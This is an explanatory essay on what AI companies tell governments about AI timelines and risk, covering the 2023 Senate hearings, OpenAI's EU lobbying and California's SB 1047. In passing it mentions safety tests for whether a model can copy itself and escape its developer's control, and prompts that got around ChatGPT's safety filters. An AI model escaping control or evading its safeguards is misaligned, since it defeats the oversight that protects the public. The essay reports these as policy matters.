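# What AI companies tell governments about how soon powerful AI will arrive and how strictly it should be regulated

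## Two kinds of urgency and two criticisms of AI companies

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) tell governments what the technology will do and how the law should respond. Their executives testify at hearings and publish essays, their policy staff answer official consultations in writing, and their lobbyists meet legislators in private. The best-known are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and Microsoft. Officials listen partly out of necessity, because the companies build the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and know things about them that outsiders cannot check.

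AI companies repeatedly tell officials that transformative AI is close and that AI is dangerous enough for the law to constrain the people who build it. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Companies also speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), powerful AI or superintelligence, and they rarely define these terms the same way. Some critics accuse the companies of making AI look more powerful or more imminent than it is, while others accuse them of leaving officials too calm about its dangers. The two groups mostly disagree with each other, but both accusations could be partly true.

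### Urgency about capability, urgency about risk

Capability urgency means telling officials that transformative AI is close and that they must act on that expectation. Almost any action counts, including faster permits for power plants, export controls on chips, and public money for data centers. Risk urgency means telling officials that AI's dangers need binding rules soon, where a binding rule is a legal duty on developers that an authority can enforce. A promise that a company can drop at will is a voluntary commitment, even if the company made it formally.

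A risk warning is a statement that AI is dangerous, and it may not include a request for a rule. For example, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The remarks that Nolan reported contained no proposal for a law, so by themselves they do not count as risk urgency.

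Binding rules also vary considerably in strength. A transparency law makes developers publish safety practices or report incidents but, unlike a licensing system, does not let the government block a model. If a company asks for a federal rule together with preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, its request can remove more duties than it adds. Asking for regulation also does not prove good faith. Economists and political scientists use the term regulatory capture for regulation shaped to serve the regulated firms, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can bear.

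### The inflation critique

The inflation critique is that companies made officials think AI was more powerful, or that powerful AI was closer, than the evidence supported. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, made one of the fullest versions of this argument in a 2025 account of the "mythology" around AGI. It said AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other use of money or attention. A government that believes AGI is close has a reason to subsidize data centers, excuse their harm to the climate and leave existing AI systems unregulated in the meantime. AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, worried about Japan, spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that failed to meet its own goals.

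AI Now argued that AGI was not close, relying heavily on a survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. About 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) cited the same figure to officials and warned that the public suffers when policymakers "buy the hype". The figure is weaker evidence about timing than these uses suggest, because the question concerned a method rather than a date, and researchers outside the companies could not see unreleased models.

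Salvaggio makes a stronger case about definitions. In one published conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, the meaning of AGI shifted from doing anything a person can do at a computer, to "extraordinarily capable" systems, to systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. An official who picks up a date for AGI from such talk has not learned what is supposed to happen then. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and treats the field's name as marketing, coined for a grant proposal in the 1950s and never attached to a coherent set of technologies.

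Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a version of this criticism that depends much less on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they used "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expected AI's large economic effects to take decades, arguing that developers must turn new methods into products, organizations must adopt the products and then rearrange work around them, and each stage has its own speed limit. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they concluded that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody, including officials, anything to act on.

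Their position has since shifted in emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They now criticize many AI chief executives for predicting that society will go through a century of progress in a few years, as though clinical trials, regulation and organizational habits would not slow it down. They add that some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption. If the paper is right, an official could understand the models accurately and still be badly wrong about when hospitals or labor markets will change.

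The inflation critique also covers claims about danger. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself imposed. AI Now had earlier made a related point, that warnings of catastrophe portray flawed systems as all-powerful and so help the companies that sell them. On this point, the inflation critique directly contradicts the other criticism.

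### The deflation critique

The deflation critique is the claim that companies left officials less alarmed about AI's dangers than the evidence supported. Its best-known text is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, six of them anonymously. Eleven had ties to OpenAI and two to Google DeepMind. The signers noted that the companies themselves had acknowledged risks as serious as human extinction.

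The signatories wrote that the companies hold non-public information about what their systems can do, how adequate the safeguards are and how likely various harms are. The companies have only "weak obligations" to share some of this with governments, they wrote, and strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, while confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking. One signatory, Saunders (2024), presented the same passage to the Senate that September. On this account, the companies had a reason and an opportunity to withhold information from governments. The signatories named no specific finding that a company had kept from an official, but if they were right about the confidentiality agreements, they may not have been free to do so.

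Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, made a more direct charge when he resigned in September 2026. According to The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that executives soften their phrasing for the press but that "I hear the same people express fear privately." He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, noted that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, as did Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team. Their replies, as Nolan reported them, support Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, but his claim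 that executives soften their phrasing rests on his own word.

Coxon took AI's capabilities seriously. "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," he wrote, as quoted in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Many who make the deflation critique also accept that very powerful AI is near, so they disagree with people like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus dismissed the scenario of human extinction within five years but credited Coxon with showing what people inside the two companies think.

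*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies select leaders who believe in the upside of advanced AI and can expect to gain from it, so the companies will probably lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes companies citing geopolitical rivalry to seek relief from domestic rules. If companies do argue this way, capability urgency has some of the same effect as deflation. A rule that slows development looks like the greater danger when powerful AI seems nearly here and a rival state seems close behind.

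### How one official can make both mistakes

The inflation critique gives officials reason to worry less about AI, and the deflation critique gives them reason to worry more. If concern about AI were a single quantity, the two critiques could not both be right about the same official.

There are at least two kinds of urgency, which Kapoor and Narayanan separate in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that mass job losses have to wait for slow changes inside organizations, but that an attacker can do harm without a reorganized workplace. They doubt predictions of rapid unemployment but still think that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their original essay, argues from the other side that gradual effects on society do not show that AI is an ordinary tool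 that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

Consider an invented official with the following beliefs. The middle column is stipulated, as if someone had weighed all the evidence perfectly.

| | The evidence supports | The official believes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that transformative AI arrives by 2030 | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if it arrives | 30% | 3% |
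| Chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if it does not | 5% | 1% |
| Overall chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 | 10% | 2% |

The bottom row follows from the others. On the evidence, the overall chance of an accident is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. For the official, it is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.02. So the official expects transformative AI far too confidently but thinks a serious accident is one-fifth as likely as it is. These beliefs are consistent because the official mistakenly believes that powerful AI will be very safe.

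Correcting only one error can push the estimate further from the truth or make it overshoot. If an inflation critic persuades the official to lower the chance of arrival to 20 percent and change nothing else, the accident estimate drops from 2 percent to 1.4 percent, even further below the 10 percent that the evidence supports. If a deflation critic instead corrects the two conditional accident figures but not the arrival date, the estimate jumps to 17.5 percent, which is well above 10 percent. Both critics have told the official something true, but each has reason to think the other is doing harm.

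The example leaves out what caused the official's error. Critics of both kinds blame companies, but officials also hear from academics, journalists, security agencies and each other.

### A loud message and an inaccurate one

Inflation means claiming more about AI's capabilities than the evidence supported at the time, and deflation means playing down or withholding a danger. Giving an official nine pages on the approach of transformative AI and one paragraph on its dangers would not prove that a company had done either. The nine pages are accurate if AI is as close as the company says. If the paragraph states the full size of the danger and the company has withheld nothing important, an official who reads to the end has not been misled.

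Silence about binding rules counts as muting risk urgency, but it isn't deflation either. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI can help attackers, yet they oppose strict limits on what companies may release. They argue that adversaries can match the leading models within months, so governments would do better to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A company could hold that view honestly and describe every danger in full. It could also adopt the view because it costs the company little, and its filing would look the same.

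A company's motive for making a claim is a good reason to check the claim, but it does not show whether the claim is true. *AGI Hype*, an online essay, argues that companies gain most when officials write policy for AGI and AGI fails to arrive, because they can then sell ordinary AI under loose rules. It concedes that nobody can produce evidence of the companies' intentions. One commenter replied that they would still believe AGI was imminent even if predictions of it served mostly as hype, and that reasoning is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom a blogger quotes in *AI Hype machine*, observed that Ilya Sutskever had an incentive to talk up scaling while OpenAI needed to raise money, and a different incentive once he ran a startup with less capital. Both of his messages suited his interests, so an outsider cannot tell from those interests alone which to believe.

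It is hard to work out what the evidence supported at the time, because a forecast that came true may have been a lucky guess, and a company may have had laboratory results that justified a claim outsiders reasonably doubted. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* (2025) quotes the United Nations' AI advisory body, which thought that major AI companies have an advantage over policymakers because hype is hard to tell from reality.

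### Three questions for every document

Three questions help separate the messages in any speech, filing or letter: how soon the company expects powerful AI and how powerful it expects it to be, how dangerous it thinks the technology is, and what enforceable duty it asks the government to impose. Any combination of answers is possible. For example, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan expected the transformative effects to occur "over decades", judged that preparation for catastrophic risks was "on track", and advised policymakers to improve resilience and promote diffusion.

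Here is a filing from an invented company:

> Within three years, AI systems will do most office work as well as a trained professional. They could also help malicious users make a biological weapon. The government should speed up permits for data centers, pay for a federal testing center, and encourage developers to share their safety results.

The filing expresses capability urgency but not risk urgency. It predicts that AI will do most office work to a professional standard within three years, and it uses that forecast to support its request for permits. It also warns of a grave harm, but gives no probability or test results. It proposes no enforceable duty on developers. The government would pay for a testing center, but developers would not have to submit anything to it, and they could ignore encouragement.

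The reading would change if the company's last request were instead that Congress make every frontier developer report its safety results within 30 days or pay a fine. The company would then be asking for a binding rule, but one that counts as a transparency law because it would not let a regulator stop a model. If the company also asked that no state regulate the same subject, the effect would depend on which state laws that request eliminated.

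None of this shows whether the filing is accurate. To check for inflation, one would have to compare "within three years" with the evidence available at the time. To check for deflation, one would want to see the results of the company's own biological tests, in case they were stronger than "could" implies.

### What "consistently" would mean

A single filing like this one is weak evidence of a company's habits. To press capability urgency consistently while muting risk urgency, a company would have to forecast powerful AI soon and request no meaningful enforceable duty in most of what it told officials, over several years and under different governments, including when officials had asked about risk. That last condition matters because a company has little reason to discuss bioweapons in a submission about power lines. The best comparisons come from several companies answering the same official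 request. A company that asked for licences one year, dropped the subject the next and later took it up again would not have been consistent, perhaps because it was suiting its audience or because it changed its mind. Companies also need to be assessed separately, since an average would hide the difference between one that asks for rules and one that pays to defeat them.

One kind of communication cannot stand in for another. A bold public forecast may be meant mainly for investors, recruits and customers rather than officials. Formal filings are the easiest to compare because they carry the company's name and often answer set questions, but they are also the most likely to have been reviewed by lawyers. In private lobbying, a company can support regulation in general while opposing the clause that would bind it. Coxon alleged that executives sound more frightened in private than in public,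 but a company could also warn loudly in public and ask for very little in private. Combining the channels into a single assessment could hide a conflict between a chief executive's speech and a lobbyist's amendment. Much of the private record is also missing, so a company that said nothing publicly about a bill may still have lobbied on it.

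## 2023: company heads warn of catastrophe and ask for licences

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each asked the US Senate for a rule that would let the government keep a model off the market, which is stricter than a transparency law. Sam Altman of OpenAI testified in May, about half a year after his company released ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified in July. Congress had passed no general law on AI. The European Union was well into drafting one, and OpenAI had been asking officials in Brussels to make it less strict.

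### Altman asks for a licensing agency

Altman testified on May 16 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He had dined with dozens of lawmakers the night before and was about to tour capitals on six continents, according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress, calls for new agency*.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed three (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The first was an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The second was a set of safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. A model would have to pass these tests before deployment. The third was a requirement for audits by independent experts. When Senator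 Lindsey Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman said it clearly should. Senator Dick Durbin remarked that he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them.

The written request was softer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Registration can be much weaker than licensing, because a company that only has to register a model does not need permission to release it.

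Altman said much less about timing. In his written testimony, he compared current models to the auto-complete function on a phone and gave no date for anything more powerful. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that AGI "may take a long time", and near the end of the hearing he said that more capable systems were "maybe not, not super far" away.

Altman was also vague about the danger. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of his, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs, and Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that he had still not named his worst fear. Altman then gave a milder warning than the one Blumenthal had quoted, saying that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the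 technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong."

On the three questions, Altman gave no clear date, described a serious but unspecified danger, and asked for a strong binding rule. This is nearly the opposite of stressing the urgency of AI's capabilities while playing down the urgency of its risks. Not every technology company would have given the subcommittee the same answers. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, although she later agreed with another senator that she could imagine needing one.

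Some observers were skeptical at the time. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* described the request as "a smart maneuver", since a company that expects regulation does better to help shape it. Marcus warned the senators about regulatory capture. Altman had just told them that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that startups and open-source projects should not face burdens only a large firm could handle. That answers the simplest version of the charge, but a licence that applies only at the frontier could still protect the companies already there from a startup about to reach it.

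### A ten-year forecast and an exemption

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the kind of forecast he had not given the senators. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. This is a weak claim, since someone who put the chance at 5 percent could also call it "conceivable", but the three thought the possibility serious enough to start planning for.

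Their main proposal was an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The three also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year, or that major governments might set up a joint project for existing efforts to join. They advised against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, which they thought would require something like a global surveillance regime and might still fail.

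These were drastic ideas for a company to propose about its own business, but none had a deadline. OpenAI wrote that the world would "eventually" need such an agency. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could act after that. OpenAI was asking governments to enforce very little in 2023.

The post also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which it called burdensome. It described the risks of existing systems as in line with those of other internet technologies, and raised the concern that applying the same standards to weak systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones. This exemption is some evidence against regulatory capture because it spared small rivals, although it also covered everything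 that OpenAI was then selling.

### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and many academics.

These three executives signed the statement, so it is hard to argue that they hid their belief in such a grave danger. But the statement included no date or probability and called for no law, so by the definitions used here it is a risk warning and not risk urgency. An executive could consistently sign it and oppose every later AI bill.

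Amodei mentioned the statement when he testified that July but did not rely on it heavily. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he described the long-term risks as "at least potentially real" but too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach easily. He recommended working on nearer dangers first, partly as practice for the larger ones.

### Amodei puts a date on biological weapons

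Of the nearer dangers, biological weapons concerned Amodei most. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people cannot learn from Google or a textbook. The models of 2023 could supply some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he wrote that there was a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems without safeguards would supply all the missing steps, and many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack.

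He supported the timetable with a rough formula, in which the power of an AI system depends on three quantities multiplied together:

- the number of chips used in training, which was growing by a factor of 2 to 5 each year;
- the speed of the chips, which was doubling every one to two years;
- the efficiency of the algorithms, which was roughly doubling each year.

Multiplying the low figures gives growth of about 6 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2), and multiplying the high ones gives 20 times (5 × 2 × 2). Over two years that comes to between 32 and 400 times.

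The formula shows why Amodei expected large changes soon, but it measures only what goes into a model, not how much better a model with 100 times the input would be at guiding a novice through laboratory work. To judge that, the senators had to rely on Anthropic's tests, which Amodei described "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered private briefings and said that the officials and researchers already briefed had all found the results disquieting. There are obvious reasons not to publish instructions for finding the gaps in a weapons program, but the secrecy meant that anyone who wasn't briefed had to rely largely on his word for the size of the danger.

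At the July 25 hearing, transcribed in a second *Transcript* by Hendrix (2023), Amodei told Senator Josh Hawley to aim for restraints by 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", or "we're gonna have a really bad time." He expected the risks from truly autonomous AI to arrive later, though perhaps not much later.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned that AI was much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence. This was broader than the warning to which Amodei attached a date, which was about misuse of biology. In the Hendrix transcript, the witness who directly made the point about human intelligence was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He said that he and other researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and now thought it could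 come within a few years or decades.

Amodei asked for legislation requiring all new models to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. A company could not deploy a model that failed, so the rule would work much like a licence, though he did not call it one. He also called for strict cybersecurity standards for storing models. Under questioning, he supported a duty to report failures and a mechanism for recalling models that turned out to be unsafe.

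He told the senators that rigorous standards could cause "a substantial slowdown" in his own industry, because developers found AI systems hard to control even when they made safety a priority. He said this "may be a necessary outcome", so it is difficult to say he was playing down the risk.

The plan was weakest on enforcement. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the tests, but NIST develops measurements and standards and does not regulate companies. Congress would have had to give it new powers or find another enforcer. In the hearing, Amodei said he did not mind whether a new or existing agency did the job, as long as it happened fast.

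His recommendations were also partly self-interested. He wanted tighter control over chips and chipmaking equipment, and he warned that releasing large models for anyone to download was heading down "a very dangerous path". Restricting such releases would have hurt Meta, which had just released its Llama 2 model, far more than Anthropic, which kept its models on servers it could control. His technical point is still sound, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that other people have already copied.

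### Seven companies make promises to the White House

Four days before Amodei testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and work on watermarks that would identify AI-generated audio and images. The commitments contained no forecast, and no authority could enforce them. At the July hearing, Blumenthal praised them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". He said that on some of the most serious issues, the companies had promised only to give attention to the problem.

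Companies can use promises like these to argue that a law is unnecessary, but Amodei told the subcommittee that Congress could go further by making the tests mandatory and requiring models to meet set standards before deployment. Meta and Amazon were also willing to make the promises, but that is not evidence that they wanted a legal duty or opposed one.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. Providers of "high risk" systems must meet strict requirements, such as transparency, traceability and human oversight. While the law was in draft, officials considered whether this category should include general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks and whose makers do not know how customers will use them.

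*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes OpenAI's part in that debate, using documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. In September, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a white paper that stated, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had lobbied similarly, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies a general model to a risky task.

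OpenAI objected to several specific provisions, and most of its objections match changes that legislators later made:

| Provision under discussion | What OpenAI wanted | Text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk status for general-purpose systems | No such status by default | No such status; a shorter list of duties for makers of "foundation models" |
| High-risk status for systems whose text or images could pass as authentic human work | Deletion, with reliance on the Act's labeling rules | Amendment absent |
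| High-risk status for AI in education and employment generally | Exceptions for tasks such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | Exemption close to OpenAI's wishes, according to Daniel Leufer of the advocacy group Access Now |

OpenAI also wanted providers to be able to make safety updates quickly, without first going through a potentially long official assessment, which is easy to defend on safety grounds.

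Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." The order of events is consistent with that claim but does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because two much larger companies wanted similar ones. The June text would still have required makers of foundation models, which are powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, to prevent illegal content, disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material and assess risks. It was not the final law, because the Parliament still had to negotiate with the EU's member governments. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on providers of the most capable models.

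The records show that at a meeting on March 31, 2023, OpenAI staff told officials that the company could adjust its instructions to the AI so that it refused to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo noted that researchers had already found prompts that got around ChatGPT's safety filters. If the staff left that out, they made the safeguard sound firmer than it was, which is closer to playing down the risk than to ordinary lobbying over a clause. Six weeks later, Altman gave the Senate a fuller account, writing that GPT-4 refused more than 99 percent of requests for disallowed content but that OpenAI's models could still produce such content in some cases.

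### Rules for future systems but not for current ones

When TIME asked OpenAI about the white paper, a spokesperson said that European policymakers had requested the company's views and that the Act had changed a great deal since. Altman had already given the Senate a better defense when he told Hirono that he wanted licences "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. *Governance of superintelligence* made the same distinction the following week. On this account OpenAI did not contradict itself, because it wanted strict rules for systems that might endanger everyone and light ones for a text generator.

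Much of the record is consistent with this. OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman testified, and it was about GPT-3 and similar systems. The company also supported some rules for existing products. It accepted the labeling requirement in the EU draft, and a spokesperson told TIME that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. Altman told the senators that the law should require people to disclose when an image is AI-generated.

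The defense is weaker against the wording of the objection. In the white paper, OpenAI complained that the draft might capture "all our general purpose AI systems" by default, which is an objection about a whole class of product, however capable it becomes. OpenAI released GPT-4 six months after it sent the paper. Keeping general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category would also have kept out stronger later models, unless legislators wrote a separate rule for them. The parts of the white paper that Perrigo reported did not propose such a rule. A Commission source said of the earlier meeting in June 2022 that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

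Altman's examples also blur the line between current and future systems. He told Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade people was one of his greatest concerns, with an election a year away. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him on which capabilities should require a licence, he said that the ability to persuade or manipulate would be a good threshold, and so would the ability to help create new biological agents. Under the persuasion threshold, models already on the market might have needed a licence, which is not what he told Hirono. He was improvising, and he had offered to send Ossoff a considered answer. But "future systems" has no fixed meaning until someone writes the threshold down, and until then a company can argue that its current product falls just below it.

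In May 2023, the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning and said that the company had no plans to leave. The age of the white paper does not explain this episode, since he was supporting the creation of a licensing agency that same month while objecting to a law that was close to adoption.

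Both positions may have been sincere, but a licence for AGI would have required nothing of OpenAI in 2023, whereas high-risk status would have brought legal duties for products it was already selling. A company can also drop its request for a future rule before the rule binds it, and by May 2025 Altman was warning senators against requiring government approval before release. Leufer's criticism is sharper because it does not depend on AGI. He told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted to officials about its safety measures but refused when they proposed making those measures a legal minimum. This is somewhat unfair, since high-risk status would have added requirements well beyond what OpenAI was already doing. Still, the company could have proposed its existing practices as the legal minimum, and there is no sign in the reported documents that it did.

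The public record shows that AI companies spoke openly about risk in 2023. Two of the leading developers asked in open session for mandatory approval before release, and one of them said that progress might have to slow as a result. However, the Brussels documents show that when officials had a draft law covering products already on sale, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google worked to reduce the duties in it. The documents do not show whether Anthropic would have behaved differently, because in 2023 Amodei had not yet been presented with a draft of the law he was asking for.

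## 2024: companies meet a major state safety bill

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have put enforceable safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all wrote to lawmakers about the bill. Amodei had asked the US Senate for mandatory safety tests in 2023, and Anthropic was now responding to a specific bill with deadlines and fines.

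### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described such models as "not yet known to exist". A company that further trained another developer's covered model would become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

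The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. The definition covered other similarly serious harms, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

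A developer would have had to take these steps:

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The company had to publish a redacted copy.
2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.
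3. Each year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance. It had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages, with no stated cap, or order a company to stop before anyone was harmed.

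The bill was weaker than the licensing Altman requested in 2023, because no agency had to approve a model in advance, but stronger than a transparency law, because a court could block a release. It did not cover the models already on sale, as Altman had wanted.

### How it changed

Early versions of the bill gave the state more to supervise. The first would have required developers to decide whether a model qualified for a "positive safety determination", according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. To qualify, a developer would have had to reasonably believe that the model did not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. By June, the bill required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk and created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers.

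On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly's Appropriations Committee a long list of requested changes. The committee passed an amended bill on August 15, with changes that Wiener had proposed in response to Anthropic and others, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported. Anthropic got some of what it wanted:

| Subject | Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
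| Contents of the safety protocol | Leave them to the company, and let courts weigh the protocol's quality after a catastrophe | Required contents remained, under a looser "reasonable care" standard that took account of the protocol's quality |
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
| Action before any harm | Limit it to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Main fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible earlier |
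| Uniform public prices for computing and model access | Delete | Deleted |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Delete | Kept |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Extend from 72 hours to 15 days | 72 hours |

### Objections to the danger

Trade and policy groups denied the danger most plainly. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), they called the harms the bill targeted "theoretical" and pointed out that nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. They also cited research concluding that language models cannot learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Eight organizations signed, including the Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom, according to R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*.

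Both arguments are weak objections to this bill. The absence of past disasters gives little evidence that models more powerful than any that existed then would be safe, and a model could help a person make a weapon without being able to learn independently.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not dispute the danger. Anthropic wrote in July that the trend in capabilities suggested a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks needed the attention of defense and intelligence agencies, which suggests that it considered the risks real. Newsom therefore heard some of the bill's opponents call the danger hypothetical while OpenAI, also an opponent, treated it as a matter of national security.

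### Objections to the remedy

Meta objected mainly to the bill's methods. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener in June that Meta shared the goal of safe development but that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also called the bill's obligations on open-source providers unrealistic. Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, and it argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they were held responsible for everything other people did with their code.

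The final bill partly met that objection. It required a developer to be able to shut down only those copies it controlled, and anyone who spent enough on further training took over responsibility. But the developer still had to judge before release whether modified copies would pose an unreasonable risk, and that test is harder to pass for a company that cannot recall its model. Whether this counts against the bill depends on how dangerous the models become.

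Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A Reuters story in ThePrint attributed a similar warning to Meta. Both warnings are predictions about investment, not about whether the tests would work.

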